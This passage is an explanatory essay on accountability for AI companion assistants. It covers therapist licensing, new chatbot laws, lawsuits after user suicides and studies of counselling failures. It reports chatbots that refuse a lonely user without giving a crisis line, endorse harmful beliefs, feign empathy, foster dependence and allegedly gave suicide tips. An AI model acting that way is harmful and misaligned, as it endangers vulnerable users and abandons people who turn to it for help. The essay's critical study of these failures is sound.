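The assistant should stop making the suggestions. He is an adult making a decision about his own social life, and nothing he has written suggests immediate danger. The assistant should save the instruction with its date so that the suggestions don't start again in the next conversation. It also shouldn't make them indirectly, for example by recommending a recipe for six.

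Before dropping the subject, the assistant can tell him once what its notes show, since a change over six months is easy to miss. It might say that he mentioned friends seven times in January and once in June, acknowledge that he may be telling it less, and ask whether this is how he wants things. Like the warning about Mill's bridge, this checks whether he knows what he is choosing. If he said in January that he hoped to join a climbing club, the assistant can ask whether he still wants to, but it shouldn't hold him to it.

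He might reply that his father is ill and he spends every weekend at the hospital, in which case the assistant has misread him. Or he might say that he likes his evenings as they are. The assistant could then ask whether he ever wants it to raise the subject again. If he says "ask me at New Year", he has given it permission to question a habit he may have formed by then. If he says "never", it should respect that too.

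The user might instead admit that he hates being alone but can't face anyone. His wishes then conflict, and the assistant can offer to help with something small, such as a two-line message to one friend. If he declines, it should keep talking to him as warmly as before. It can still answer honestly if he later asks whether he has become isolated.

His instruction doesn't cover an emergency. If he writes in September that there is no point in going on, the assistant should ask whether he is thinking of killing himself, and if so, who could be with him tonight. But the drop from seven mentions to one doesn't by itself justify notifying his trusted contact or switching him to another model, because many people see less of their friends after moving house.

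The company still has work to do after the assistant stops suggesting that the user see friends. It shouldn't send him evening notifications to bring him back, and it should find out whether users like him see less of their friends when the assistant is warmer. If it invites users to take a week off, as suggested earlier, it should let him decline all such invitations. If thousands of people ask the assistant to stop suggesting friends, the company should check how often the assistant was doing so before concluding that they are in denial.

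## Who holds therapists and AI companies to their rules?

If the man in Leeds tells his assistant to stop suggesting friends and it carries on, he can complain to the same company that trained the assistant and wrote its rules. A therapist's client can complain to people other than the therapist, some of whom can end the therapist's career.

### What stands behind a therapist's code

American psychologists usually need to earn a doctorate, complete a long period of supervised practice and pass a national exam before a state board will license them. To test whether supervision helps clients, Bambling and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 127 people with depression to supervised or unsupervised therapists. Clients of the supervised therapists improved more and were less likely to drop out. But those therapists had also met their supervisor once before treatment began, so the researchers couldn't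 tell whether that briefing or the later supervision made the difference.

A professional association can expel a psychologist who breaks its code, but only the licensing board can take away the right to practise. After a complaint, the board investigates and may order retraining or supervision, or suspend or revoke the licence. Specific rules are easier to enforce. The Psychology Council of NSW's *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026) explains that Australia's new code replaces general principles with explicit standards, and that breaches may lead to regulatory action. For example, physical contact now needs a clear, evidence-based reason, but this rule could also prohibit a harmless hug.

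A client can also sue for malpractice. To win, the client has to prove that the therapist owed them a duty of care, fell below the profession's standard and caused them harm. In many American states, a therapist who has sex with a client can go to prison.

### Most injured clients never complain

All of this depends on somebody reporting the therapist, and few people do. In Pope and Vetter's survey of psychologists, only about 12% of the 958 clients who had been sexually involved with an earlier therapist had filed a formal complaint. Gartrell and colleagues (1987) found that therapists also rarely reported their colleagues: 65% of the American psychiatrists they surveyed had treated such a patient, but they had reported only 8% of the cases.

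Some of that silence protects the client. The psychologists' code doesn't require them to report a colleague when reporting would breach a client's confidentiality, so a client who wants to keep the affair secret can prevent a report. Clients who do complain have to describe the affair to strangers, and it may be their word against the therapist's.

The system may still deter misconduct. Pope analysed the national surveys and found that the share of therapists who admitted to sex with a client fell by about 10% a year. Fewer therapists may have done it as the penalties grew, or fewer may have admitted to it, and the surveys can't show which. Removing offenders should help in any case, because a therapist who has exploited one client is more likely than others to exploit another. But a psychologist who loses a licence can often keep seeing people as a life coach, because most places don't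 license coaches.

### What the new chatbot laws require

No board licenses AI assistants, and until recently no law specifically covered how they should treat lonely or suicidal users. Legislators have since tried several approaches.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban became law on 1 August 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025). Therapists may use AI for billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it treat clients or detect clients' emotions. If they want AI to help with notes from a recorded session, the client must agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count.

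An app marketed as an AI therapist plainly breaks this law. A general-purpose assistant that comforts somebody after a panic attack is a harder case, because the act defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve mental health but exempts public self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. A company might avoid the ban by dropping the word "therapist", although people seem to confide in these products whatever they're called.

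California and New York let companies offer companionship on certain conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* counts their laws among the first on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, on 1 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service.

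The two states differ on reminders. New York requires companies to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a human. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a reminder every three hours only for users the company knows are minors, and that reminder must also suggest a break. Adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

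In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would regulate users' relationships with it much more closely. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in when either became extreme. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user announced a plan to die by suicide. Companies would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours and not obstruct them when they tried to leave, which would rule out the manipulative farewells described earlier.

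Illinois forbids therapists to let software detect a client's emotions, while the Chinese draft would require companies to use software in much the same way. Monitoring for dependence has the drawbacks described earlier, so the Chinese approach would be easier to defend if it also barred companies from using the results to sell things.

### Is a general-purpose assistant a companion?

SB 243 covers AI systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. A long-memory assistant does all these jobs but isn't limited to them, so it appears to be covered. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims similarly advises that, for chatbots outside the exemptions, the product's purpose doesn't determine whether the law applies.

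New York's definition depends more on what the company intended. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The company behind the widower's assistant could argue that it sells a productivity tool, so his evening conversations might have legal protection in California but not in New York. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

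Even in Los Angeles, the widower would gain little from SB 243 beyond its suicide procedure. The law has no rules on what an assistant may remember, whether advertisers may benefit from those memories or how a company should retire a model. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were suicidal or if the software showed a helpline more readily.

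Children in California will get more protection. On 10 September 2026, the state's governor signed Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

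From July 2027, the law also requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to submit to independent audits, according to a summary by CalMatters (2026). The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The state's attorney general can obtain the audit report for cause but must keep it confidential, so parents choosing between two assistants won't be able to compare their audits. One version of the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, the bill that became Adam's Law, describes the audit as a check on a company's internal controls, processes and systems, so a company could pass even if its assistant treated a child badly.

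The penalties vary too. Illinois can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, while Californians injured by a breach of SB 243 can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. At its ad revenue rate last August, OpenAI would earn $10,000 in just over five minutes. But if Illinois counted each affected user as a separate violation, fines for 100,000 users could reach $1 billion. How regulators and courts count violations may matter more than the amounts in the statutes.

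### Lawsuits after a death

Families suing AI companies have relied mostly on older law. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The case and four other suits over harm to young people settled in principle in January 2026, according to *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well chatbots provide emotional company. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, which the company has denied causing.

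A malpractice case against a therapist is simpler in one way, because other therapists can testify about what a competent therapist would have done. No profession has set such a standard for AI assistants. Courts could develop one case by case, but if a case settles, no jury decides what the company should have done. But these families may have a complete transcript, which therapy clients almost never have.

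State governments have more money and can act on behalf of many users at once. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced California's suit in November. That suit concerns cybersecurity incidents during the development and testing of models, so it does little for people who confide in ChatGPT.

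Lawsuits work best for serious injuries that someone can trace to particular messages. A user who has slowly stopped seeing friends will rarely have a case or think to look for a lawyer.

### Could a company owe its users loyalty?

A broader duty might reach such cases. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies, like doctors and lawyers, invite trust, collect sensitive information and know far more about their users than their users know about them. He concluded that the companies should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's, and companies wouldn't automatically breach them by making money from personal data.

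In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to the idea that technology companies should owe a duty of loyalty to their users. Many large technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that directors can't also be loyal to users if the company earns its money by keeping those users online and targeting ads at them. They also feared that a vague promise of loyalty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model.

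Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law. A company can't dump waste in a river to benefit its shareholders, and it couldn't betray its users to benefit them either if a statute forbade it. Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, also concludes that corporate law is no obstacle.

This answers the legal objection but leaves a practical one. Even if the law put users first, the company would still have a financial incentive to act against them, and somebody would have to catch it doing so. A duty of loyalty should prevent the gambling relapse of the man in Ohio from influencing which hotel ads he sees, but his lawyers would have to show that the company had been disloyal. Under a flat ban on using memories to choose ads, an inspector could just check whether the ad software had access to them. The duty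 and the ban would work better together than either would alone, because the duty is more useful against conduct that nobody thought to ban, such as Meta instructing Muse not to point out that a message remains after a user asks it to forget that message.

### Can anyone test an assistant's conduct?

Inspectors also need a way to judge what an assistant tells people. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues at Brown University compared language models with professional codes. For 18 months they observed seven trained peer counsellors who were writing instructions to make models follow cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people question unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors tested the instructions in 110 sessions, playing the client themselves, and met weekly to discuss what went wrong.

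Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers had made these by taking public transcripts of real people talking to human counsellors and replacing the counsellors' replies with a model's. They used the psychologists' assessments and the counsellors' discussions to identify 15 risks in five groups.

| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Fit with the person | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the person's experience |
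| Collaboration | Talking too much; imposing solutions; endorsing unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blaming people for their own distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Claiming to understand; posing as a companion to build a bond |
| Discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Safety and crises | Leaving people who know little about therapy or AI more exposed to mistakes; mishandling crises; failing to recognise its limits and refer people elsewhere; abandoning people who raise sensitive subjects |

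In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born, and the model replied as if this were true. In another, a lonely client wrote at 3:30 a.m., and the model replied that it could not help. It recommended a professional or a trusted person but gave no crisis line. One of the psychologists called this unethical because the client had been talking about rejection and its reply was another rejection.

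The study is good evidence that instructions alone didn't prevent these failures, but it doesn't show how common they are. The researchers tested early models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, and didn't set out to measure how often human counsellors make the same mistakes. Some of the judgements are also disputable. The practitioners considered "I understand" deceptive when a model wrote it, though many users probably read it as ordinary politeness.

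CompanionBench tests newer models on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues trained a model on real users' messages to play 500 people, most of them based on anonymised conversations. Each simulated person has secrets and reveals them only if the chatbot earns it, for instance by showing that it has understood, but withdraws if the chatbot lectures. They had 28 models talk to all 500 in English and in Chinese, replying 20 times in each conversation, and AI judges scored the results.

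One of the ten scores covers boundaries and safety. A model scores well if it doesn't diagnose people, refuses requests warmly, directs people in crisis to help and avoids encouraging dependence. In English, the average scores ranged from 7.56 to 9.47 out of 10, and every model scored higher in this category than in any other.

But the judges also counted 1,169 specific violations in the five most serious categories in English. Of these, 1,155 (98.8%) involved promising too much or fostering dependence, and only three were unsolicited diagnoses. The models had evidently learned to avoid giving unsolicited diagnoses, but were much worse at avoiding promises that software can't keep.

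That count needs some caution, because the judges treated fewer than half of these violations as truly serious. One was for telling a user "I'm happy to just sit here with you", which is minor. Liu and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't show that a model is safe. The benchmark leaves out acute crises on ethical grounds and has no human counsellors for comparison.

### Passing a test and failing over a year

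A single conversation is too short to reveal some failures. Suppose that in each conversation, an assistant has an independent 0.2% chance of discouraging the user from seeing a friend. A tester who runs 100 conversations has an 82% chance of never seeing this. A user with 364 sessions, the median in the chat histories that Min and colleagues collected, has about a 52% chance of experiencing it at least once.

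Other failures appear only across several conversations. A tester would be right to approve any single reply to the woman who came to rely on her assistant to check messages to her manager. If she had taken those messages to a therapist instead, a supervisor who discussed the case every month might notice the pattern.

Memory also changes the model's input. A test usually begins with an empty memory or a short summary, but after a year of use the model may receive dozens of notes, some of them wrong. The company may also have replaced the model several times by then, so the user may no longer be talking to the one that passed the test.

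It would help if developers gave a model a year of realistic notes before testing it and repeated the test after every major update. But tests with simulated users can't measure whether real people become lonelier, so companies would also need year-long trials like the one suggested earlier.

### Which safeguards could an assistant have?

Incident reporting would be fairly easy to copy from medicine. A company could be required to tell a regulator within 15 days of learning that a user has died or suffered serious harm after relevant conversations. The report would include what the assistant wrote, what the software detected and what the company changed, but it should leave out names and details that would identify the user. These reports would be more useful than a yearly count of helpline referrals, and they could help other companies avoid the same mistake.

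Clinicians who don't work for the company could provide some of the supervision by reading long chat histories from users who have agreed to it, looking for patterns that can't be seen in a single chat. The sample has to be large to catch rare failures. If one history in 1,000 contains a serious failure, a random sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including one, while a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. People who volunteer their chats may differ from those who don't, so reviewers should also look at histories from users who have complained.

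Those users need somewhere to complain. An independent office could take a complaint from someone whose assistant keeps bringing up her miscarriage, obtain the relevant records with her permission and order the company to fix the problem. She would have better evidence than most therapy clients because the conversation is in writing. But people who depend on an assistant may be the least likely to complain about it, just as most clients never report a therapist who has exploited them, so the reviews would still be necessary.

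AI assistants have no good counterpart to a therapist's licence, which one person can lose. A therapist who is tempted to exploit a client could lose their income and a reputation built over decades by doing so. A model has no career to protect, and withdrawing it would also harm the users who rely on it. Inside the company, the people who trained the model, wrote its instructions and set its sales targets share responsibility, and each can plausibly blame the others.

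Iftikhar and colleagues suggest certifying AI systems marketed for mental health, with regular audits and penalties, perhaps modeled on medical device approval. For a general-purpose assistant, a regulator could suspend new sign-ups or a harmful feature while letting existing users keep their access. This would cost the company money without ending thousands of users' relationships with the assistant at once.

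A law could also require one senior executive to certify each year that the company has reported its incidents and acted on its reviewers' findings. American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts and can face prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Adam's Law imposes something similar on the auditor, who doesn't run the company. An executive who had to certify would have a personal reason to check what the assistant tells people.
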